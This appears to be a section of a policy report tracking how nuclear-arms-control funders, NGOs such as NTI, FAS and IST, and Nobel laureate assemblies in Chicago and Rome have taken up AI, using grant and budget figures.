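Ploughshares, formerly the Ploughshares Fund, gives much smaller grants to a wider range of groups. Its *Steadfast in a Fractured World* (2025) lists 58 grants for the year to June 2025, worth about $3.1 million in total. The average grant is around $54,000, the largest is $190,000, and none of the grant descriptions mentions AI.

Many recipients lobby, organize or speak for people already harmed by nuclear weapons. Ploughshares paid for watchdog groups near the weapons laboratories in New Mexico and California, education about nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands, and visits to Congress by Americans seeking compensation for radiation exposure. It also supported diplomacy with North Korea and research on nuclear aspects of the war in Ukraine.

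One of Ploughshares' own programmes touches on AI. In September 2025 Ploughshares helped start Women Transforming Global Security, a network of former heads of state, officials and scholars. The organizers have since identified norms on AI and nuclear risk as one area where the members could work together, and they also want to work on climate policy. This is well short of a reorientation on the scale of change set out earlier.

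Adding the Ploughshares grants and Carnegie Corporation's six other grants to the 31 raises the total to $21.5 million and lowers the share for AI alone to about 4 percent. The periods do not match exactly. Some small grants may still be missing, since Ploughshares' staff can approve up to $50,000 between board meetings, according to Ploughshares' *Applying For a Grant*, but it would take a great many of them to change the result.

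The groups that Ploughshares supports would struggle to get money from the consortium because of its funding criteria, not because of AI. In their second call, the consortium's members said they do not usually prioritize general advocacy or public awareness campaigns unless the applicant can show how the work will influence decisions about nuclear risk. MacArthur's evaluators had looked for a similar "line-of-sight". A local watchdog group may find this influence hard to show, whereas a think tank with contacts in the Pentagon can at least describe how its report could affect a decision.

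### Funders that also pay for AI safety

Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute fund work on both AI safety and nuclear weapons, so they have the most obvious motive to steer nuclear money toward AI. Longview says it is interested in doing so. Its *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* begins its list of priorities with the effect of new military technologies on deterrence, "with particular focus on the AI-nuclear intersection".

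Carl Robichaud and Matthew Gentzel manage the fund. Robichaud ran nuclear grants at Carnegie Corporation for more than a decade, while Gentzel has been a policy researcher with OpenAI and a research director at the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Their second priority, however, is the traditional work of figuring out what arms control could look like now that New START has expired and how to get reluctant governments to negotiate.

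Longview's choices in the consortium were also mostly traditional. It backed ten of the 12 projects, none of which is about AI alone. Only the one at Perry World House is about emerging technologies in general. Three are about space, and the others include work on China's weapons material, the risk that Russia might exploit a crisis elsewhere, and the effects of nuclear war. Longview also makes nuclear grants outside the consortium and may fund AI projects that way, but it chose these ten itself from nearly 500 applications.

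Carnegie Corporation, the field's established funder, supplied about $3 million of the $5.4 million in the consortium's first round. The new money from Longview, PAX sapiens and the unnamed funders was modest, at most $2.4 million in total. That is far below the $10 million a year that Toma had expected from Longview alone, but the consortium is only one of the channels through which Longview gives.

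Founders Pledge is named as a backer of only one project, an effort by the British group Inter Mediate to strengthen crisis communication between rivals such as India and Pakistan. Carnegie Corporation gave $400,000 of the $440,000, and there were no other funders, so Founders Pledge must have given the remaining $40,000. A single contribution of that size provides almost no evidence about its priorities.

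These figures show how funders divided their nuclear budgets. A funder that cares about both nuclear weapons and AI safety makes a more important choice earlier, when it decides how much to spend on each. If it moved $5 million from nuclear work to AI safety, no list of nuclear grants would show the move, and the AI share of its nuclear grants might even fall. Longview Philanthropy publishes no AI safety total beside its description of the nuclear fund, so readers cannot tell from its nuclear grants which subject gets more of its money, or whether one grew at the other's expense.

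Neither Coefficient Giving nor the Future of Life Institute is a named member of the consortium. Either could be among its unnamed funders, but the count excludes any grants they make directly to nuclear organizations. There is at least one such grant, from the Future of Life Institute to the Federation of American Scientists for work on AI. The pool is so small that another $1 million for AI and nuclear weapons would roughly double AI's share of the 31 grants, from 6 percent to about 13.

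## What have nuclear NGOs and think tanks changed?

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) made one of the larger changes at a nuclear organization since 2023, using a grant from the Future of Life Institute to start a $1.5 million project on AI and global risk. Two other US organizations have also changed a good deal, with NTI opening a programme on AI and other new technologies and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) starting a course on AI for people who work on nuclear policy.

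NTI and IST each have a standing programme with its own staff, which is step 3 on the scale of change. The FAS project was at step 2 because it ended with its grant, although FAS has permanent AI staff in another department. Most of the other organizations covered here have added AI to work they were already doing. No organization covered here has changed its name because of AI, and NTI spent only 4 percent of its 2025 budget on its new programme.

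### Nuclear Threat Initiative

NTI launched its programme, FutureSafe, in early 2025 and hired Dimitri Kusnezov to run it. Kusnezov, a theoretical physicist, had just left the Department of Homeland Security as under secretary for science and technology. He had earlier held a senior AI post at the Department of Energy. Ernest Moniz, then NTI's chief executive, knew him from the Department of Energy.

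The Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) *Announcing FutureSafe* lists three nuclear tasks for the programme. FutureSafe would look for risks and opportunities where AI and other new technologies combine, and set out what AI could mean for modernizing nuclear weapons. It would also encourage new AI tools for the traditional nuclear work of detecting secret weapons programmes and verifying agreements. NTI's biology team would handle a fourth task, safeguards for AI tools that help people engineer living things.

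That January, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's outside science advisers met to discuss where the organization should focus. Two of their five themes were about AI and nuclear weapons, according to the group's *NTI Advances Agenda to Tackle Future Challenges*. The others were biosecurity, space, and the effects of nuclear explosions on systems such as supply chains and banks.

NTI's accounts for 2025, in Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Meeting the Moment* (2026), show how much money followed:

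| Area | Spending in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | $4,848,646 | 21% |
| Communications and public education | $4,132,924 | 18% |
| Management | $4,088,960 | 17% |
| Global nuclear policy | $3,623,940 | 16% |
| Nuclear materials security | $3,211,467 | 14% |
| Fundraising | $1,614,257 | 7% |
| FutureSafe | $851,168 | 4% |
| Government relations | $579,613 | 2% |
| Other programmes | $238,169 | 1% |
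| Total | $23,189,144 | 100% |

The two nuclear programmes together cost eight times as much as FutureSafe, and communications cost nearly five times as much. NTI's communications work included advising the makers of *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear missile heading for the United States.

The 4 percent excludes AI work in other programmes, and the biology programme probably does the most. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, NTI ran an exercise for officials and technologists in which extremists used AI to engineer a pandemic virus. It then launched the AIxBio Global Forum, which brings AI companies together with biosecurity experts. In June the forum published a warning signed by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. NTI has since started a working group with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization,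 on how to test whether AI models can help people do dangerous biology.

Other biology work at NTI, such as persuading research funders to check proposals for safety risks and training young biosecurity specialists, has little to do with AI. Three of the five biology sections in NTI's 2025 report discuss AI. NTI doesn't publish how much of its biology budget goes to AI work, but even a fifth would be more than FutureSafe costs.

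Biology therefore competes more for attention at NTI than work on AI and nuclear weapons does. NTI spends more on biology than on either nuclear programme, though its biology donors might not have given the same money to nuclear work.

FutureSafe's current status is hard to judge. It is still on the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) website, but the *Priorities* page lists only two current projects under it, both about biology. That page is a poor guide, because it lists no active projects under "Reduce urgent nuclear risks" even though NTI was running several. NTI's 2025 report is better evidence. It devotes pages to reactors, nuclear testing and Hollywood, but names FutureSafe only in the spending table.

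The programme may have produced little on nuclear weapons so far, or other teams may now do that work. NTI's nuclear staff are starting to work on AI themselves. A new dialogue with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies will bring together former US and Chinese officials to discuss nuclear risks, with particular attention to AI and outer space.

NTI also lost its president, Joan Rohlfing, who left in June 2025 to start a company with her son. The company, Triastron Technology Corporation, aims to use AI to reduce nuclear risk. Rohlfing had been on NTI's staff since its founding and president since 2010, and she still supports at least one of its campaigns. Moniz stepped down in November 2025, and Christine Wormuth, a former secretary of the Army, replaced him.

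The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) fits step 3. In 2021 it had one paper on AI and nuclear weapons, by a fellow and an intern. It now has a named programme that costs most of a million dollars a year. NTI also credits Moniz and Rohlfing with expanding its mission to include AI and emerging technologies where they affect nuclear and biological security. Taken literally, that would put NTI at step 5, a changed mission, but the budget is a better measure because adding a sentence to a mission statement requires no spending.

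Meanwhile, NTI has continued its other nuclear work, which doesn't depend on AI. In 2025 it helped convene a group of former senior officials who wrote a strategy for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. It organized businesses, veterans and test victims in Nevada against a return to explosive testing, and the state legislature unanimously passed a resolution supporting their position. With two partners, it worked on getting new reactors built safely and developed a tool that compares 35 reactor designs.

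### An older campaign with a new argument

Rohlfing still supports NTI's campaign for nuclear "fail-safe" reviews, in which a government checks its own safeguards against the unauthorized, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. NTI persuaded the United States to carry out a review, which ran from 2022 to 2024, and has since tried to interest other nuclear-armed countries in doing the same.

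In February 2025, Rohlfing led a group of former US officials to New Delhi to meet more than 20 Indian officials and experts. A month later, she and Sam Nunn, the former senator who co-founded NTI, held an online workshop with 20 Pakistanis. A second workshop in Beijing followed in October, and the US delegation also met senior officials from China's foreign ministry and the Communist Party. In November, the Chinese government published an arms control document with language on preventing unauthorized or accidental launches, and NTI sees its influence there. That is possible, but the goal is so uncontroversial that a government could easily support it without NTI's help.

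Campaigners cited AI mainly as a reason for urgency. In the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), NTI and four other groups warned that AI in warning systems, threat assessments and decision-making could raise the risk of nuclear use. They also cited cyberattacks, international tension and the erosion of arms control. Their recommendations were much the same as before and included no rule specifically for AI. They said every nuclear-armed state should strengthen its safeguards, perhaps through a fail-safe review, and the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers should consider a joint statement of support.

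By September 2026, NTI had put AI in the title of an article on fail-safe reviews, but its July report on 2025 describes the same campaign without mentioning AI. Counting titles would suggest a turn to AI here, although the people, the workshops and the request have changed very little. The argument is still reasonable, because new software in a warning system is a good reason to check the safeguards around it.

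### Federation of American Scientists

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has worked on more than nuclear weapons for most of its history. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded it in November 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, and it took its current name the next year to signal a broader purpose. It now also works on climate, energy, government capacity and technology policy.

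The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) does its nuclear work in its Global Risk department, which covers nuclear policy and "other emerging global threats", according to *FAS Taps Jon B. Wolfsthal as New Director of Global Risk*. Wolfsthal was in charge when the Future of Life Institute gave FAS $1.5 million in September 2024. The grant was for 18 months of work on how AI affects nuclear weapons, biology, military autonomy and cybersecurity, according to *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024).

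That is about $1 million a year, slightly more than NTI spent on FutureSafe, but only part of it went to nuclear questions. Two of the project's six workshop papers are about nuclear weapons. If each subject cost roughly the same, the nuclear share would be around $500,000 for the whole period. FAS has not published a breakdown, so the true figure could be quite different.

The project's staffing was partly temporary. Yong-Bee Lim, who led it, joined FAS in March 2025 to work on nuclear weapons, AI, space and other technologies (Federation of American Scientists (2025)). FAS advertised for a senior adviser on a contract of 15 to 25 hours a week that would end in May 2026 (Federation of American Scientists' *Senior Advisor*). In the final report, Lim thanks a core team of seven others: four people in communications, one in government affairs, an AI policy specialist and a project associate.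 Lim separately acknowledges the support of the people who count nuclear warheads.

#### The nuclear roundtable

In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and foundations to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, also took part. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes the discussion.

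Participants found the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons useful up to a point. Governments developed nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies are developing AI, mostly for commercial reasons. The International Atomic Energy Agency can also define how much plutonium or enriched uranium is significant for making a bomb. In a paper written for the meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment argued that a similar threshold for computing power is much harder to set, partly because an AI system's danger also depends on its data, design and training.

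They also thought it was a mistake to support or oppose all use of AI in nuclear forces, since parts of the nuclear enterprise already use it. They sorted the possible uses into eight groups, from maintenance and weapons research to planning, decision support and the direction of forces. An AI system that predicts when a missile part will fail is much less worrying than one that advises a president during an attack. One panellist pointed out that delay can be useful in a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk. The Pentagon's AI strategy, published a month earlier, by contrast promotes rapid adoption.

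The participants thought the most urgent problem was that policymakers did not know enough about AI models to write precise rules for them, and AI developers did not know enough about nuclear operations to foresee how their models might behave in a crisis. Testing is also weak. A model can be very good at one task and surprisingly bad at a similar one, so a general certificate of quality is little evidence that it is safe in a warning system.

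FAS drew up a list of policy options from the discussion, without claiming that the participants endorsed them. The list begins with a firm rule that AI may not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, which few people dispute. A more useful suggestion addresses what FAS calls "function creep". A tool that an agency introduces to sort satellite images could gradually become part of how commanders choose targets, without anyone deciding that it should. FAS proposes requiring a new review, new tests and new authorization for any such change.

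#### How the project ended

The project's final report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), is mostly about AI in general. It compares three views of the technology: that it is overhyped, that it is powerful but manageable, and that it is a path to autonomous systems that people may be unable to control. It treats risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, a formula common in security work. Its recommendations include better testing of AI models, tighter security for the most capable ones, and stronger cyber defences. It lists nuclear systems as one of several settings where AI needs independent review.

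By FAS's count, the project had held six roundtables and six briefings for policymakers, and more than 300 people had attended its workshops. In 2024 FAS had planned to end the project with a global summit, but it ended in May 2026 with a gala at the International Spy Museum in Washington, which included a panel on the report and AI awards (Federation of American Scientists (2026)). The awards went to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, a youth activist, the head of an industry group and two senators, all for work on AI rather than nuclear weapons.

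FAS continued to work on AI after the grant ended, but outside its nuclear department. In October 2026 its technology policy staff announced a new group of AI safety fellows, chosen from 3,700 applicants. FAS's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) lists biosecurity, worker training and the testing of AI models for government use among their topics. FAS as a whole is therefore at step 3, but its nuclear work on AI has reached only step 2.

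#### Counting warheads

FAS is best known in the nuclear field for its Nuclear Information Project, which estimates the size of every country's arsenal from open sources. This work has continued alongside the AI project. In July 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated that China had about 600 warheads, with more in production.

Other organizations depend on these figures. SIPRI summarizes them in its yearbook. Hans Kristensen, who directs the project, is also a main contributor to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. In the Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), Kristensen said the number of warheads available for use had risen steadily since 2017.

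Matt Korda and Eliana Johns, two of the four people who wrote the China estimate, also helped with the February roundtable, so the AI project took some of their time. It can't have taken much, since the team was still publishing detailed estimates, but the team is small and has few hours to spare. FAS does not say how many hours the project took.

### Institute for Security and Technology

IST was already working on technology and nuclear weapons before 2023, so turning to AI was a smaller change for it. In June 2021, Carnegie Corporation gave it a 14-month grant to study how technological change affects nuclear stability, including in command and control (Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*).

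Its centre for nuclear issues now lists three projects. The first studies AI in NC3, and the team took its early findings to US Strategic Command's deterrence symposium in summer 2026, as Cortino describes. The second, CATALINK, is a proposed communications system that leaders could rely on in a crisis. The third is the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator, the training course that Carnegie Corporation's $400,000 grant pays for.

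Two of the three nuclear projects are about AI, a higher proportion than at NTI or FAS. If IST's nuclear centre were a separate organization, it might well be at step 4, where AI takes a large share of the budget and staff. But a list of projects is weak evidence of that, because it does not show how many people work on each. IST also has a large cybersecurity programme and another on AI itself, which covers chip export controls and the danger of AI systems that improve themselves.

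#### The accelerator

Carnegie Corporation justified the accelerator by saying that most nuclear experts in universities and civil society lack the technical knowledge to judge how AI will affect deterrence, escalation and arms control. This is half of the problem that the FAS roundtable identified two months later. The accelerator is meant to train 25 to 30 mid-career people a year for two years, with the grant paying roughly $7,000 to $8,000 per person.

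Participants in the AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator keep their jobs while they attend a week of technical training in the San Francisco Bay Area, join monthly online seminars and work in small groups on practical projects, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST)'s *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026). The exercises cover early warning, managing escalation, verification and crisis communications. For the first year, IST preferred applicants from the United States and friendly countries.

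More than 100 people applied, and IST chose 26. The names and employers in Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) break down as follows:

| Employer | Participants |
|---|---|
| US government and military, including the Naval Academy | 14 |
| US weapons laboratories, a weapons plant and a defence research institute | 6 |
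| NATO and the United Nations | 2 |
| NGOs (NTI and the Union of Concerned Scientists) | 2 |
| A civilian university | 1 |
| A foundation (Longview Philanthropy) | 1 |

Only three of the accelerator's 26 participants came from NGOs or civilian universities, the group whose lack of knowledge Carnegie Corporation had stressed. IST may have had good reasons, since it selected partly for closeness to decisions, and an officer who briefs generals on nuclear options probably has more influence on how the Pentagon uses AI than a professor does. But the accelerator has so far done little to retrain the nuclear NGOs, and it has taken very little of their staff time, since NTI and the Union of Concerned Scientists sent one person each.

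The first group spent five days in the Bay Area in July 2026. *On the Ground in Silicon Valley* (Mishra, 2026) describes how IST designed the week, and *Two Black Boxes* (Murphy, 2026) draws on the week to argue that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to learn each other's subjects. Mishra and Murphy both work for IST, so their accounts are not independent evidence that the training worked. A better test would be whether participants later write different rules or buy different software. It is too early to know, since the first year's programme runs until the end of December.

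The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is already recruiting for the accelerator's second year. Its *Call for Applications* (2026) sets a January 8 deadline for 2027 candidates. The grant covers two years, so the accelerator will need new money to continue after that.

### Smaller changes elsewhere

The Arms Control Association and the European Leadership Network are at step 2. They share one of Carnegie Corporation's two AI grants with an AI risk group. The European Leadership Network also signed the February 2026 fail-safe statement. Its chair, Des Browne, is vice chair of NTI, which makes the cooperation less surprising.

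The Arms Control Association still treats AI as one subject among many. Its website has a blog series on emerging technology alongside others on Iran, North Korea and disarmament. In August 2026 it published *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance*.

SIPRI was already publishing on AI and nuclear weapons by 2019, so it has changed less than its recent output might suggest. Germany's foreign ministry has since funded more of this research. SIPRI has a standing research area for emerging military technologies, which is separate from the one for weapons of mass destruction but covers more than AI. SIPRI seems to fall between steps 2 and 3.

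In its 2026 yearbook, SIPRI calls the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) an "area of growing uncertainty". The chapter containing this remark otherwise surveys the world's nuclear arsenals. The yearbook's press release, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), also leads with nuclear weapons.

The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group of former ministers, officials and scholars from the region, signed the fail-safe statement too. It had helped NTI and the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank, hold the October 2025 workshop in Beijing. The joint statement is a step 1 change because AI is one of several arguments in it.

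The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which lost its largest grant when MacArthur left, received neither of Carnegie Corporation's two AI grants. This is not enough evidence to place the center on the scale, because it may have written about AI without a dedicated grant.

### Did anyone refuse to turn?

Some organizations have kept AI at the edge of their work, which is different from publicly refusing to take it up. One example is the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). Its 2026 report on nuclear spending found that the nine nuclear-armed states spent nearly $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, 19 percent more than in 2024. Susi Snyder, who co-wrote the report, mentioned fears about AI in an interview as something that made the growth in arsenals even more alarming (Space War's *Nuclear weapons spending hits record high amid new 'arms race'*).

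The Nuclear Information Project is a similar case. It is the best-known nuclear team at FAS, and it kept counting warheads while FAS ran a project on AI. An organization's place on the scale is therefore a poor guide to what any particular nuclear expert there works on.

The table below compares the organizations. "Other nuclear work" means work that does not depend on AI.

| Organization | What changed | Known cost | Other nuclear work | Step |
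|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTI | FutureSafe programme; AI added to the case for fail-safe reviews | $851,168 in 2025, 4% of spending | Nuclear testing, weapons spread, materials, reactors | 3 |
| FAS | Project on AI and global risk, 2024–2026; AI safety fellowships | $1.5 million for the project, only partly nuclear | Estimates of nuclear arsenals | 2 for nuclear work, 3 overall |
| IST | AI accelerator, added to its NC3 work | $400,000 over two years for the accelerator | Crisis communications | 3 |
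| Arms Control Association | Joint project on AI in nuclear operations | $500,000 over two years, shared | US nuclear policy, Iran, North Korea | 2 |
| European Leadership Network | Partner in the same project | Part of the same $500,000 | Fail-safe reviews, European security dialogue | 2 |
| SIPRI | More research on a subject it already covered | Not published | Yearbook survey of nuclear arsenals | 2 to 3 |
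| Asia-Pacific Leadership Network | Joint statement that cites AI | None known | Fail-safe workshop in Beijing | 1 |
| ICAN | AI mentioned as an added danger | None known | Nuclear spending and abolition | Below 1 |

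## How did disarmament movements and Nobel laureates take up AI?

In July 2025, a group of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts met in Chicago to discuss how to prevent nuclear war, and gave AI one of the nine paragraphs in their list of demands. A year later, a larger group with many of the same organizers met at the Vatican to discuss both AI and nuclear war. Its declaration calls for eliminating nuclear weapons, as disarmament movements always have, and also asks governments and companies to make it possible to slow AI development. The campaigns for abolition also took part, though their main demand has hardly changed.

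### Chicago, 2025

Two physics laureates, Brian Schmidt and David Gross, and the University of Chicago physicist Daniel Holz first proposed the Chicago meeting, according to Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* (2025). About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts came. The Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War described the laureates' role as "a stand-in for the world's collective conscience". The experts supplied knowledge of weapons and treaties.

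AI was a minor subject. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) lists panels on eight topics, including AI in nuclear command systems, nuclear winter, missile defence, nuclear testing and weapons in space. The recommendations in the final declaration take up nine paragraphs, most of which make several demands, so published counts differ. Pugwash, one of the hosts, counts nine recommendations, UChicago News counts 13, and the assembly's website gives 14.

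In the AI paragraph of *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), published in full by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the signatories ask governments to talk to each other about the technology. They also ask nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, allow more time for decisions, and involve at least two people in any decision to use them. They justify this "two-person rule" by the fallibility of humans, not of AI. UChicago News reports that participants also wanted AI to help detect secret nuclear tests, but the declaration does not mention this.

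### Who took the subject to the Vatican?

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which American and Soviet doctors founded in 1980, initiated the 2026 meeting with the group behind the Chicago assembly. Pugwash was again an organizing partner, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* again supported the event. Former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, who had helped organize the Chicago assembly, also signed the new declaration, according to The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026).

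The Vatican hosted the discussions at Castel Gandolfo, the pope's summer residence, and the participants presented their declaration at Rome's city hall on July 16. IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) gives two reasons for the choice of host. The Catholic Church supports abolition, and Pope Leo XIV had just published an encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching, that called for limits on AI. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports Schmidt's more practical reason, that a laureate might reach a million people but the pope can reach two billion.

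IPPNW had been interested in AI for over a year when the encyclical came out in May 2026. In January 2025 it held a webinar with Pugwash and ICAN, the abolition campaign. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate, and Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company. That October, at its world congress in Nagasaki, IPPNW set up a working group on AI and nuclear weapons, according to its *Nuclear Weapons and AI*. The group has no published budget, so it is hard to tell whether it is a standing programme.

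Besides helping with the assemblies, Pugwash brought 20 specialists together in Rome the day before the Vatican meeting to discuss AI in early warning and command, AI as an aid to verification, and lessons from nuclear arms control for governing AI (Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026)). A workshop and a webinar are step 1 on the scale of change. Pugwash has also hired a fellow for "science and security", but that title is too broad to show whether the job includes AI.

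The biggest difference from Chicago was who came. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reported that more than 200 people attended, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jason Pruet of OpenAI sat on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems with Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association. The organizers had announced 30 laureates and laureate organizations. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin reported that over a dozen laureates signed on the day, about as many as in Chicago. Most of the growth in attendance therefore came from AI researchers, religious leaders and other guests.

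### Why put the two subjects together?

The organizers' general claim was that nobody can govern AI and nuclear weapons separately. Their most direct reason was that AI in warning and command systems leaves less time for human judgement. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), adds some indirect routes to war. AI could put many people out of work and so sharpen economic competition between nuclear-armed states, help hackers attack infrastructure, and spread so much false information that governments no longer trust each other enough to negotiate.

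Another argument was historical. Karen Hallberg, Pugwash's secretary general, compared the present with the start of the nuclear age, which the declaration describes as a missed chance to avoid living in permanent fear. These arguments lead to different policies. If the danger is AI in command systems, the remedy is rules for a few militaries. Only the historical argument, or one like it, explains why a meeting about nuclear war would ask AI companies to slow down.

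IPPNW used AI mainly as a new argument for its old goal of abolishing nuclear weapons. In a speech at Castel Gandolfo, *Humanity…must summon the moral courage to prevail* (Muller, 2026), IPPNW co-founder James Muller said that AI software will go on merging with nuclear weapon systems, that nobody can stop this, and that the only solution is to get rid of the hardware. IPPNW's press release puts abolition in the headline and does not mention slowing AI.

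Muller is right that the merging has begun. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command called AI "integral" to the command's mission and said it helps staff analyse large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). But the military can use AI to analyse data and still keep it out of launch decisions, and on its own website IPPNW asks the nine nuclear-armed states to keep AI out of command and control. IPPNW presumably wants that ban as a stopgap until abolition. The ban will be hard to win if the campaign also tells people that AI in nuclear systems is unstoppable.

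### The two declarations compared

| Subject | Chicago, 2025 | Rome, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition | The only way to remove the risk, but a long-term goal | Negotiations with an agreed time frame, and support for the treaty that bans nuclear weapons | Stronger |
| US, Russian and Chinese arsenals | A successor to New START, and talks with China | A halt to arms racing and new talks, with no country named | Weaker |
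| Nuclear testing | No explosive tests, and the test ban treaty in force | Nothing | Gone |
| Missile defence | No massive investment by China, Russia or the United States | Nothing | Gone |
| Weapons in space | An updated Outer Space Treaty | Nothing | Gone |
| Two-person rule | At least two people in any decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing | Gone |
| Effects of nuclear war | More research, and support for a UN panel | A shared pool of data on nuclear weapons, AI and other threats | Weaker |
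| Crisis communications | More secure lines and more talks on preventing crises | Stronger crisis communications | Similar |
| Decision time | More time | More time, lower alert levels and a move away from launch on warning | Stronger |
| Human control | "Meaningful and enhanced" control | No launch decision by a machine, and a treaty against "reckless" use of AI in nuclear systems | Stronger |
| Fail-safe reviews | Nothing | Reviews by all nuclear-armed states | New |
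| AI development | Dialogue between governments | Liability for developers, a way to halt self-improving AI, and a coordinated slowdown | Much stronger |

Two of the Rome text's six principles, on the development and the governance of AI, do not mention nuclear weapons, and only the final one is mainly about nuclear disarmament. Even so, the demand for abolition became stronger. The proposals lost were mostly practical steps that governments could take while keeping their weapons.

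New START expired between the two meetings, so the Chicago demand on it was out of date. That explains some of the gaps, but nothing comparable had happened to the test ban or the Outer Space Treaty. The organizers had not lost interest in these subjects, however. In January 2026 the *Bulletin*'s experts were still asking nuclear-armed countries to rule out explosive tests. The gaps are better evidence of how much 200 people could fit into one short text about two subjects than of what each organization now works on.

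The two-person rule is short, but its absence from the Rome text matters. The Chicago signatories wanted to stop leaders such as the US president from ordering a nuclear attack alone, whether or not AI was involved. The Rome text requires a human to make the final decision, and a president who ordered an attack alone, even out of fear, would meet that requirement.

### Objections to the Rome text

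The fullest criticism came from Nikita Gryazin, a fellow at the European Leadership Network, who supports the declaration's aims. In the network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Gryazin points out that the Chicago text had more specific proposals on human control and decision time, and doubts that "disarming" nuclear weapons and AI is one task. Governments can count nuclear weapons and eventually destroy them, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that militaries already use for intelligence, planning and cyber operations.

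A defender of the declaration could answer that it does treat nuclear weapons and AI differently, because it asks for the elimination of nuclear weapons but only for evaluations, monitoring and restraint in AI. Gryazin accepts part of this answer and notes that the text combines its disarmament goals with practical measures such as the fail-safe reviews that NTI promotes.

Another objection is that governments may need years to negotiate a treaty on AI in nuclear systems. Gryazin would start by adapting existing tools, such as hotlines and advance notice of military exercises, to cover AI. For example, governments could agree on how to contact each other after an incident involving an AI system. Gryazin thinks this could go on alongside treaty talks, so the disagreement with the declaration is mostly about what to do first. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of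 Terror* (2026), Kimball prefers a binding agreement but would also accept a quicker option, coordinated promises by the main nuclear powers to keep human control. He also suggests technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that stop AI systems from taking steps toward nuclear escalation.

The proposed treaty also depends on the word "reckless", which the declaration does not define. Any military will say its own use of AI is careful. A complete ban would be clearer and closer to what IPPNW wants, but it would also cover harmless uses such as maintenance. The vague word probably made it easier for people with different views to sign, but it leaves the hardest question, which uses count as reckless, to whoever drafts the treaty.

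The call for a slowdown is the furthest from the nuclear field's usual subjects, but some people in the AI industry want something similar. Clarke reports that on July 29 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, a request Clarke calls vague. There is no sign that the Rome meeting prompted the request.

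### The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*

The *Bulletin* links the two assemblies more closely than any other organization does. Holz, who chairs its Science and Security Board, helped propose the Chicago meeting and spoke at the press conference in Rome. The *Bulletin*'s editor, John Mecklin, moderated the panel with Pruet and Kimball and co-wrote the magazine's report on the event, so the report is partly a participant's account.

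Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin* in 1945. It has long covered other dangers too, and now divides its work into nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies. Each year its board sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic estimate of how close humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 the board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

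*It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' statement explaining its Doomsday Clock setting, discusses AI prominently but mostly outside the section on nuclear risk. The section on disruptive technologies begins with AI. It warns that heavy dependence on opaque systems in nuclear command could be dangerous even when a human makes the decision, then discusses disinformation at much greater length. The section on nuclear risk mentions AI once, in a list of things the great powers are racing to do. It recommends arms control between the United States and Russia, dialogue among all nuclear adversaries, and no explosive testing.

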